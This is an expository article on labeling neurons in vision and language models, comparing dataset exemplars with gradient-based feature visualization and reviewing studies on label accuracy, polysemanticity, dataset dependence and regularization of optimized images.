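# Feature visualization and dataset exemplars as tools for labeling neurons in vision and language models

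## Two ways to find out what a neuron responds to

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or a guess at the next word, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs are good. The trained network therefore comes with no description of what its parts do. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to describe those parts, often one neuron at a time. They find inputs that strongly activate a neuron and write a short description, called a label, of what those inputs share, such as "dog fur" or "phrases that introduce an example".

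*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the procedure to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. Labeling neurons is also a first step towards reverse-engineering an artificial network from its weights. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the neurons' outputs to its variables, whose meanings a reader must know to understand the code.

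To get an input that strongly activates a neuron, researchers can search a collection of real inputs or construct one by optimization. Vision researchers have long used both methods, but language researchers have mostly had to rely on search.

### Units in pictures and in text

"Neuron" means slightly different things in vision and language research, so *unit* here means whatever part of the network someone is trying to label. A unit's *activation*, written a(x), is the number it outputs for an input x.

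A vision network takes an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. CaffeNet, the classifier Nguyen and colleagues use in their demonstrations, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. Changing any of these numbers slightly still gives an image. Most networks in this literature are convolutional, which means that a layer slides a small window of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of outputs is called a *channel*, and a neuron is a single cell of that grid. Because all the cells share their weights, they detect the same thing in different places, so researchers often label the whole channel, using its average activation over all positions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) work mostly with whole channels and call them by names like "mixed4e, unit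 55", which gives the layer and the channel. Their network is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

A language model takes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector of continuous numbers. (A vector can lie halfway between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", but no token does, which causes most of the difficulty in optimizing text.) The model then alternates between two kinds of layer, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each position separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix of weights, add a constant to each entry, and pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function. Each number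 that comes out is the activation of one *MLP neuron*, the language-model counterpart of a channel in a vision model.

An MLP neuron has an activation for every token, and that activation depends on the preceding text because the attention layers have already mixed in some information from it. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons that fire on the token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

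### The two tools

Take a dataset D and a small number k. A unit's *dataset exemplars* are simply the inputs at the top of the list:

exemplars = the k inputs x in D with the largest a(x)

For images, k is commonly nine. For text, Elhage and colleagues showed raters about twenty snippets per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens shaded by activation.

A *feature visualization* is the solution to an optimization problem:

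x\* = the x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x), over all possible inputs

R(x) is a penalty that grows as x departs from natural inputs, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without some penalty or constraint of this kind (*regularization*), the answer for an image tends to be a field of noise that excites the unit enormously and tells a person nothing. The usual way to look for x\* is gradient ascent. It starts from a random image x₀. At each step the computer works out how a small change in every pixel value would affect the objective, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that raises it:

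xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · (∂a/∂x − λ · ∂R/∂x)

where ε is the size of the step. This is the training procedure turned around, since the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

The definitions differ mainly in where x may come from. Exemplars must be members of D, while x\* can be any input. Because D is a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, some input excites the unit at least as much as the best exemplar does, although gradient ascent may stop before reaching it and the penalty R may rule it out. If R were zero for every member of D and infinite for everything else, x\* would be the top exemplar. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a spectrum from unregularized optimization to dataset search.

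Feature visualization and dataset exemplars support different conclusions. Everything in an optimized image is there because it helped raise the objective, so *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats feature visualization as establishing a causal link between the pattern and the unit's firing. Exemplars show how the unit behaves on the inputs it actually receives, and may reveal a second kind of input that also activates it.

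### One unit, followed to its label

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs a million photographs through an image classifier, records the average activation of channel 212 in a middle layer for each one, and sorts the photographs by activation. The top nine are close-ups of dogs, with activations between 14 and 18. "Dog" would be a natural label, but "snout", "eyes" and "brown fur" would also fit, because all nine photographs contain all three. Studying these photographs more closely won't show her which of these features the channel responds to.

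She then tries feature visualization, starting from colored noise, on which the activation is close to zero. After several hundred optimization steps, the activation has reached 31 and wavy brown strands fill the image, with no eyes or snout. She goes back to her sorted photographs, looks further down, and finds a shaggy rug with an activation of 12. She crosses out "dog", writes "dog fur", considers "shaggy brown texture", and goes on to channel 213.

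In real cases, an optimized image can mislead and exemplars can be ambiguous. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first got an optimized image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dog heads. They then optimized several images at once while pushing them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The exemplars broadly agreed, and included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. For unit 4b:409, Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, that the exemplars would fit a detector for dog heads, snouts, or some fur texture found only on heads. The optimized image combined snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, and he settled on something like a dog head.

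### Right, complete, or merely convincing

The label "dog fur" is correct for channel 212 if inputs that fit the description excite the channel. To test this, the researcher needs new pictures of dog fur, because she chose the exemplars for their high activations. A correct label may still be incomplete, since something quite unlike dog fur may also excite the channel. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront. Labeling that unit "rows of produce" would be correct but would leave out its response to storefronts. A researcher can feel very sure of a label that is neither correct nor complete.

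Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turn the first two matters into numbers. They read a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the text that the label names. Precision is then the share of the named inputs on which the neuron fires, so it measures whether the label is right. Recall is the share of firing inputs that the label names, so it measures completeness. (Gurnee and colleagues use the same two words the other way round, because they treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept, where Huang and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron.)

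Huang and colleagues tested labels from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described all of the roughly 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. The labels' precision averaged 0.64 and their recall 0.50, so on average a neuron did not fire on about a third of the text its label described, and half of the text that did make it fire fell outside the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

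The test counted any activation above zero as firing. This lowers recall, because faint responses to unrelated text count against the label. If anything, it raises precision, so the precision of 0.64 is more worrying than the recall. The original scores also did not predict which labels would hold up. Among the 300, their correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All 300 had high scores, and so narrow a range would weaken any correlation, but a reader who trusted the scores would still have been badly misled.

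People's confidence in their interpretation of a neuron needs to be measured separately from their accuracy. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two images would excite a unit, and recorded both how confident they were and how often they were correct. Most studies of labels do less. The raters in *Softmax Linear Units* had one or two minutes per neuron to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation, and that some plausible interpretations would turn out wrong on closer inspection. The raters also applied different standards. One of the three accepted about 20% of the neurons in ordinary models, while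 the other two accepted about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to overlook small activations.

### Units with more than one meaning

Some units have no good short label. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *monosemantic* if it activates for exactly one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognize, and *polysemantic* if it activates for several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is InceptionV1's unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, but rejected the idea because the optimized images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things. Nguyen's grocery store unit also responds to two very different-looking scenes, but it is not polysemantic in this sense because produce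 and storefronts are both parts of a grocery store. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the distinction still takes some judgment, since people differ on what counts as one feature.

Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

A unit can also be monosemantic over only part of its activation range. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". Almost everything that activates it above 5 is a phrase of this sort, but many other prompts activate it more weakly. Whether "phrases that introduce an example" is a complete label depends on how strong an activation must be to count as a response. InceptionV1's curve-detecting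 units are among the most clearly monosemantic, and *Curve Detectors* makes a detailed case that any second function would have to be rare.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread many of them across several neurons. This has led many language researchers to label directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) instead of individual neurons. They find these directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are often easier to label than neurons.

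*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the directions that sparse autoencoders find. This weakens one reason for setting neurons aside, although sparsity doesn't necessarily make them easy to label.

### Two fields with unequal tools

In a 2020 talk, Olah said that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. In 2022, Elhage, Olah and colleagues found that raters could quickly think of a plausible label for about 35% of the MLP neurons in ordinary language models.

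The percentage of neurons judged interpretable is slightly higher for language than for vision, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The vision figure counts neurons that people felt they understood after long study with many techniques, and the remainder includes neurons they may not have got to. The language figure is based on impressions formed in a minute or two. The researchers' own reports suggest that language neurons are harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues write that polysemanticity seems "especially severe" in standard language models, and that they made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of such models despite significant effort, while the early layers of InceptionV1 were where the vision work had gone best.

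The people who labeled InceptionV1 had both exemplars and optimized images, while the people who labeled language models had only exemplars. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had successfully applied feature visualization to text-only language models, apart from moderate success on some smaller ones. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe dataset search as the standard approach for language models and feature visualization as "underexplored" there. This difference in tools leaves two explanations for why vision neurons have seemed easier to describe. Language neurons may in fact be harder to describe. Alternatively, researchers may find more labels, or feel surer of them, when they have a vivid optimized image beside the photographs than when they have only text snippets. In that case, some of the apparent clarity of vision networks comes from the extra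 tool.

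## What top-activating examples show and what they hide

Language researchers have had to rely on dataset exemplars, so whatever exemplars leave out is likely to be missing from their labels. Collecting exemplars takes four steps:

1. Choose a dataset and run every input in it through the network.
2. Record how strongly each unit activates on each input. For a channel, this is usually the average over image positions. For a language unit, researchers usually keep a snippet of text around each strong activation.
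3. Sort the images or snippets by activation, separately for each unit.
4. Show the top few to whoever will write the label, sometimes with a sample from further down the list.

The labeler may be a person or another model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labeled the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which they call features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model in 256-token chunks. For each feature, they gave a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They estimate that labeling a million features this way would cost about $200. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses much the same procedure for vision. It ranks images by a neuron's average activation and gives the top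 20 to a vision-language model, along with heat maps of where the neuron fired.

Finding top-activating examples requires only running the network on a dataset and sorting the inputs by activation. It works the same way for pixels, tokens and sounds because it doesn't involve changing an input slightly to see what happens. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), for example, labels the features of a music model from their ten highest-activating examples.

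One pass through the dataset is also enough to find the top-activating examples for every unit, because the network computes all its activations anyway. Saving them all would be impractical, since GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 MLP neurons would produce about three trillion numbers over 10 million tokens. But a program can keep a short list of top examples for each neuron and replace the weakest whenever it finds a stronger one. Feature visualization, by contrast, needs a separate optimization for each unit.

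### Features that occur together

Channel 212's exemplars could not show whether it responded to fur or to snouts and eyes, because dogs have all three. Similarly, a unit that responds to dog eyes will look like one for dog faces unless some photographs separate the two, such as a close-up of an eye or a dog with its eyes covered. *Feature Visualization* shows several real cases from InceptionV1. One channel's exemplars leave open whether it responds to baseballs or to stripes, and another's whether it responds to clouds or just to fluffiness. The article recommends optimized images for settling such questions, but in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* people predicted the effect of covering part of an image about as well from exemplars as from optimized images.

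Top-activating examples can make a feature that responds to a whole expression look as if it responds to a single word. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a language-model feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its automatically written label was "belt", which fits the exemplars because the expression always contains that word. The mistake became clear when a language model wrote new text from the label and the text did not activate the feature strongly.

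### Triggers too rare to appear

An exemplar list can only include what is in the dataset. If something occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of that size has about a 37% chance of not containing it. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large sparse autoencoder never activated in their 10 million tokens. That share fell to 1% when they used a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data. On the original corpus, using chunks of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 lowered it to 5%.

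A polysemantic unit with one common trigger and one rare trigger is more likely to mislead than a silent feature, which is obviously unlabeled. If both triggers excite the unit equally and one is a hundred times as common, there is a 91% chance that all nine exemplars will show the common one. The resulting label will be correct but incomplete, and the exemplars will give no sign of the omission.

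Vision researchers face the same limit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* samples activations from a million ImageNet photographs to map what an image network can represent, and notes that the map can only include activations that occur in the sample.

### The same unit on different datasets

A common trigger in one dataset may be rare in another, so the choice of dataset can change a unit's apparent meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem while trying to label units in BERT, a language model often used to turn sentences into vectors. BERT adds a marker token in front of each sentence, and its final-layer vector at that marker can represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron.

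"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences asking what a song means. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each of these lists, seen alone, would have justified a confident label, but the three labels would have been different.

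To find out how common this was, annotators noted any pattern they found in lists of ten sentences, with two people judging each list. A list held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 entries), or sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from, but not how its sentences were chosen.

| What the list contained | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
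|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample is small, probably fewer than 25 different neurons, because the 25 neuron lists are spread over the datasets.

The result for random directions seems to weaken every claim based on exemplars alone. If an arbitrary mixture of neurons gives lists as coherent as a real neuron's, a coherent list is poor evidence that the neuron is meaningful.

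In InceptionV1, by contrast, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions seem interpretable less often than neurons do. The choice of unit may explain part of the difference. A nonlinear function acts separately on each MLP neuron but not on each entry of BERT's final vector, so there was less reason to expect those entries to have meanings of their own, and the illusion may be milder for MLP neurons.

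One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that the datasets cover narrow slices of language, different enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top-ten activations did not overlap. Pooling the datasets would therefore often have hidden the problem, because all ten top examples would have come from one dataset.

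This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, they point out that BERT tends to give similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors, and neighbors tend to share a topic whether or not the direction means anything. They tested this by measuring how closely the distances among a list's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are tiny, so neighborhoods may be only part of the explanation.

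The remaining cause is the annotators, who sometimes found patterns that weren't there. One reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

Some of BERT's directions seem to keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words whose frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far above chance. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

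More recent work has found instability even between similar datasets. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had one language model label sparse autoencoder features and another score the labels, using text from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub. The Pile and C4 are both general collections, yet the ten best-scoring features on each overlapped no more than expected by chance. Drawing a new sample from the same dataset changed the top ten about as much on three of the four scoring methods.

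The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, according to automatic measures. The labels may have been stable and only the scores noisy, but such measures could easily miss a small change in wording that alters the meaning, such as "belt" becoming "under someone's belt".

### Below the top of the list

The nine top-activating photographs in a set of a million make up only 0.0009% of it, and a unit may behave quite differently on the rest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined 100 random units in ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the mix of labels changed with the range of activations used to produce them. A top-ranked image may also activate a neuron only weakly. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares each top image's activation with the neuron's median and treats a low ratio as a sign that the neuron has no clear preference.

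One remedy is to show the labeler examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with showing only the top examples, and on average the wider sample gave labels that better distinguished activating text from other text. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The label from a wider sample also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy at identifying activating snippets rose from 74% to 93%.

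Wider sampling can also make a label worse. Another feature's top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them was 89% accurate. The wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. Weak activations may include a lot of noise, and a labeler who has to account for all of it can miss a real pattern.

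Simply adding more examples helps less. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of examples per neuron from 5 to 50, their measure of how well text written from a label activates the neuron rose only from 0.63 to 0.69.

Having people check labels across a unit's whole activation range is expensive because most inputs barely activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which shows raters the more informative inputs more often and corrects for this when averaging. This cut the cost of labeling about thirtyfold in a study of vision neurons.

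### Several labels for one unit

A unit usually gets a single label, even when its examples vary. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each unit five labels. The method starts with 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of the unit's activations. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

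OpenAI's earlier project had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but it received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. Kopf and colleagues score a unit as more polysemantic when its five labels are less similar to one another. By this measure, sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 were the most monosemantic units they studied. Polysemanticity did not consistently rise or fall with depth in the network.

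Kopf and colleagues tested the labels by having a language model write text to fit each one. They then estimated how often this text activated the unit more than ordinary text did, where guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. Having five attempts raises PRISM's score, since even the best of five labels written for other neurons averaged 0.65. The real labels still scored clearly higher than that, so PRISM often finds at least one good description.

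The average over all five labels was only 0.65, about the same as for the single labels. If these neurons had five meanings each, and PRISM had found them, most of the five labels should have scored well. Some of the groups may be artifacts of the method. The algorithm always returns five groups, and it sorts excerpts of up to 512 tokens by their overall content. A neuron that fires on the word "the" could get separate labels for recipes, contracts and football reports. A human check gave some evidence against this, because a person's ratings of how varied the groups were agreed with PRISM's, but it involved only one co-author and six units.

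### Reading an image and reading a passage

A person can look over a grid of nine photographs in seconds, but text takes longer. *Softmax Linear Units* showed raters about twenty snippets per neuron. At 150 words each, that is about 3,000 words, which would take more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The raters had one or two minutes, so they must have relied mainly on the shaded tokens and skimmed the rest.

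Shorter snippets are quicker to read but may cut off the cause of the activation. In a convolutional network, a unit's activation at one position depends on a fixed window of pixels within the image, but a language unit's activation can depend on text from long before the snippet begins. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token snippets to fail for features that depend on long passages, though changing the length slightly made little difference to their average scores. Text after the marked token can also mislead readers. In a model like GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, that text cannot have affected the activation, but it looks as relevant as the rest.

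Researchers use a heat map or a crop to mark the part of an image that activates the neuron. In text, they shade tokens for people and add brackets or numbers for language models. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one format that pairs every token with a number from 0 to 10, and another that puts more brackets around tokens with stronger activations. Puri and colleagues found that numbers gave slightly better labels than brackets, contrary to earlier research.

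The marks on top-activating images and text show where a unit fired, which may not be where the cause lies. In a convolutional network, the cause is within the window around the bright spot. In a language model, it can be anywhere in the earlier text, so a mark on "belt" doesn't show that the unit fired because of the preceding words "under his".

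## How an image is optimized to excite a neuron

Exemplars can separate two features only if the dataset contains one without the other. Feature visualization avoids this limit by building an image from scratch. It starts with random pixel values and repeatedly shifts them along the gradient, which measures how a small change in each value would affect the neuron's activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Testing each of CaffeNet's input values separately would take about 155,000 forward passes per step.

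If g is the gradient at image x, a small step of size ε along it has a predictable effect:

a(x + εg) ≈ a(x) + ε‖g‖²

The added term is positive unless the gradient is zero, so the activation should rise. This prediction only holds close to x, so the steps must be small. Pixel values allow small steps because a pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image that the network can process. If every pixel had to be either black or white, the slope at black would be a poor guide to the effect of switching to white, just as the slope at one token is a poor guide to the effect of switching to another.

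Small steps do not guarantee the best possible image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the problem is non-convex, meaning the activation can have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs whichever is nearby, so the result depends on the starting noise, the step size and the number of steps.

When an image is optimized for a class, the result also depends on whether the target is the class's score or its probability. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which does not require making the image look more like a dog. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by raising the score itself, though they note that probabilities may give worse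 images because they are harder to optimize.

### Why the bare procedure produces noise

Gradient ascent without any constraint fills the image with static, and adjusting the step size doesn't remove it. Long runs tend to reveal some of what the unit detects, but the static still dominates.

Static works so well because it combines many tiny effects. Suppose that changing any one of CaffeNet's 155,000 input numbers by one brightness level out of 256, too little for anyone to notice, changes the activation by only 0.001. Gradient ascent changes all the numbers at once, each in whichever direction raises the activation, so if the effects add up, the activation rises by 155. Static also requires no coordination among pixels, whereas drawing fur requires thousands of neighboring pixels to form a pattern. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. A faint pattern, calculated from the gradient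 and added to a photograph, can make a classifier misidentify it.

The static is mostly high-frequency, meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace much of it to two common operations, though they do not claim to understand it fully. Some convolutional layers move their window two or more pixels at a time, so some pixels fall inside more windows than others. Pooling layers summarize small blocks of values, often by keeping only the largest. Both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each optimization step adds some of that pattern to the image.

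### Four ways to suppress the noise

The most direct remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels. Total variation, a common penalty, adds them all up:

R(x) = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all neighboring pixels i and j

Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. A sharp edge is also a large difference between neighboring pixels, so both methods weaken real edges along with the static. A bilateral filter, which blurs smooth areas but preserves edges, reduces the damage slightly.

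Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The optimized image must then excite the unit on average across these small changes. Static that excites the unit only when it lines up with the network's grid stops doing so when the image moves by three pixels, but fur remains recognizable. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective. The transformations may hide a unit's preference for an exact size or angle, though rotations of a few degrees can't hide much.

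Changing the coordinates used for optimization also helps. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine grain, and the strengths of these waves are its Fourier coefficients. Natural images have much more energy in the broad waves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimize the coefficients instead of the pixels, and scale them so that all frequencies have equal energy. A single step can then change broad shapes a lot and fine grain only a little. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so they measure these correlations in the training images and optimize in color coordinates that remove them.

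Unlike a penalty, the change of coordinates leaves the peaks of the objective where they were and changes only the path that gradient ascent takes. It may reach the same peak sooner or lead to a different, more natural-looking one. *Feature Visualization* has evidence for both. Images from ordinary ascent keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But the new coordinates also reduce noise when every other constraint is off. If speed is the main benefit, stopping after a certain number of steps is itself a form of regularization, and a much longer run could bring the noise back.

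For most of the article's images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined decorrelated coordinates with random transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) uses the same general approach to visualize sparse autoencoder features. It also starts from noise and applies random transformations, along with a total variation penalty.

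The strongest of the four remedies is a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into a realistic image. They had trained networks of this kind available, which reconstruct ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's internal activations. Gradient ascent then changes the code y and leaves the generator G fixed:

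y\* = the y that maximizes a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The search covers only images the generator can produce, which largely excludes static. The results looked far more like photographs than earlier visualizations did. However, some of the content in a realistic image could come from the generator, and image quality fell when the target network's architecture differed from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. They chose their settings by picking the best-looking images, so an image's attractiveness is weak evidence that it represents its neuron well.

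### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* arranges these methods on a spectrum by how tightly they constrain the image. Unconstrained optimization is at one end, followed by frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors, with dataset exemplars at the other end. Moving towards exemplars makes the images more like the real images the network receives, but it also brings back features that only appear alongside what the unit detects.

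Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert see a use for optimization even when plenty of photographs are available, because it separates the features that activate a neuron from those that usually appear alongside them. Photographs of dogs contain both snouts and fur, so they don't show which one a neuron responds to. Optimization starts from random noise, which contains neither, and gradient ascent adds a snout only if making the pixels more snout-like raises the activation. So if a neuron doesn't respond to snouts, its optimized image shouldn't contain one.

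Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron for lawn mowers. Photographs of lawn mowers usually include grass, so they can't show whether the neuron responds to the grass. Grass in an optimized image is better evidence that the neuron has learned to use the context. They also visualized neurons at different stages of training. Early on, images for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against blue ocean. By about 300,000 training steps, they showed the trunks themselves. This change could easily have been missed in a list of top photographs, because people in swimming trunks are often near water.

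The causal argument is strongest when the constraints on the image are weak. A generator trained on ImageNet, where many lawn mowers appear on grass, may produce the two together more easily than a lawn mower alone. The grass could then come from the generator's prior even if the neuron doesn't respond to it, which is the confusion that optimization was supposed to remove.

Even under weak constraints, an optimized image can contain features that raise the activation but do not belong in the label. The eyes in the first optimized image for mixed4a unit 143 may well have increased the activation. But the unit also responds to fur without eyes, so the label that image alone suggests, "dog heads", would be too narrow. An optimized image shows one combination of features that excites the unit, but not which of those features are necessary.

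### Several optimized images for one unit

A single optimization run usually produces one extreme example, whereas a dataset can show many kinds of input at many levels of activation. To compensate, some researchers start the optimization from different photographs, and others group the training images by their activations and optimize towards the center of each group. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimize several images together and add a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them.

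They borrow the measure of difference from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, they calculate how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = the sum over all positions of (response of channel i) × (response of channel j)

This table, called a Gram matrix, records which visual features occur together but not where they occur. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the images' tables:

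C = −(the sum of cos(Gₐ, G_b) over all pairs of different images a and b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and lower otherwise. Maximizing the activation and C together produces images that excite the unit in different ways.

This method produced the eyeless images that suggested unit 143 responds to fur texture. One of the new images also had upward-curving edges, whereas the first image had only downward-curving ones, so the outline of a head wasn't essential either. The researchers then used the exemplars to check a prediction they had already made. For mixed5a unit 9, the method produced several kinds of ball, so the original label only needed broadening.

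No broader label fits mixed4e unit 55, the polysemantic unit that responds to both cats and cars. Its diverse images also included foxes, and the extra images made the unit look less interpretable than a single image would have. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took units like this as a sign that individual neurons may be the wrong parts of a network to label.

The diversity term can also introduce new errors. It sometimes makes images differ by adding unrelated details, such as eyes. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, soccer balls did not separate cleanly from golf balls and tennis balls, whereas they would in a set of photographs. A detail that appears in only one of several diverse images therefore needs checking against exemplars before it goes into a label.

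### How much of the image comes from the prior

A generator that always produces realistic pictures might draw a convincing dog for a unit that responds only to a patch of brown. Nguyen and colleagues tested this possibility by training three networks, each on 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered versions of them. They cut each photograph into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then visualized the class neurons of all three networks with the same generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs.

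Images optimized for neurons trained on ordinary photographs were coherent, sharp and naturally colored, while those for neurons trained on altered photographs had cut-up objects, swapped colors and washed-out detail. The two groups of images would have looked alike if the generator had supplied the structure and color by itself.

They also asked why the images optimized for many dog neurons showed blobs of texture instead of a whole dog. They took five classes with similar problems, such as school buses and tabby cats, and moved the photographs showing the whole object in a standard pose into separate classes. Only 2% of the school bus photographs qualified. After a network was trained on the new classes, the image optimized for the standard school bus neuron showed a whole bus with wheels and windows, while the image for the neuron trained on the remaining photographs still showed fragments.

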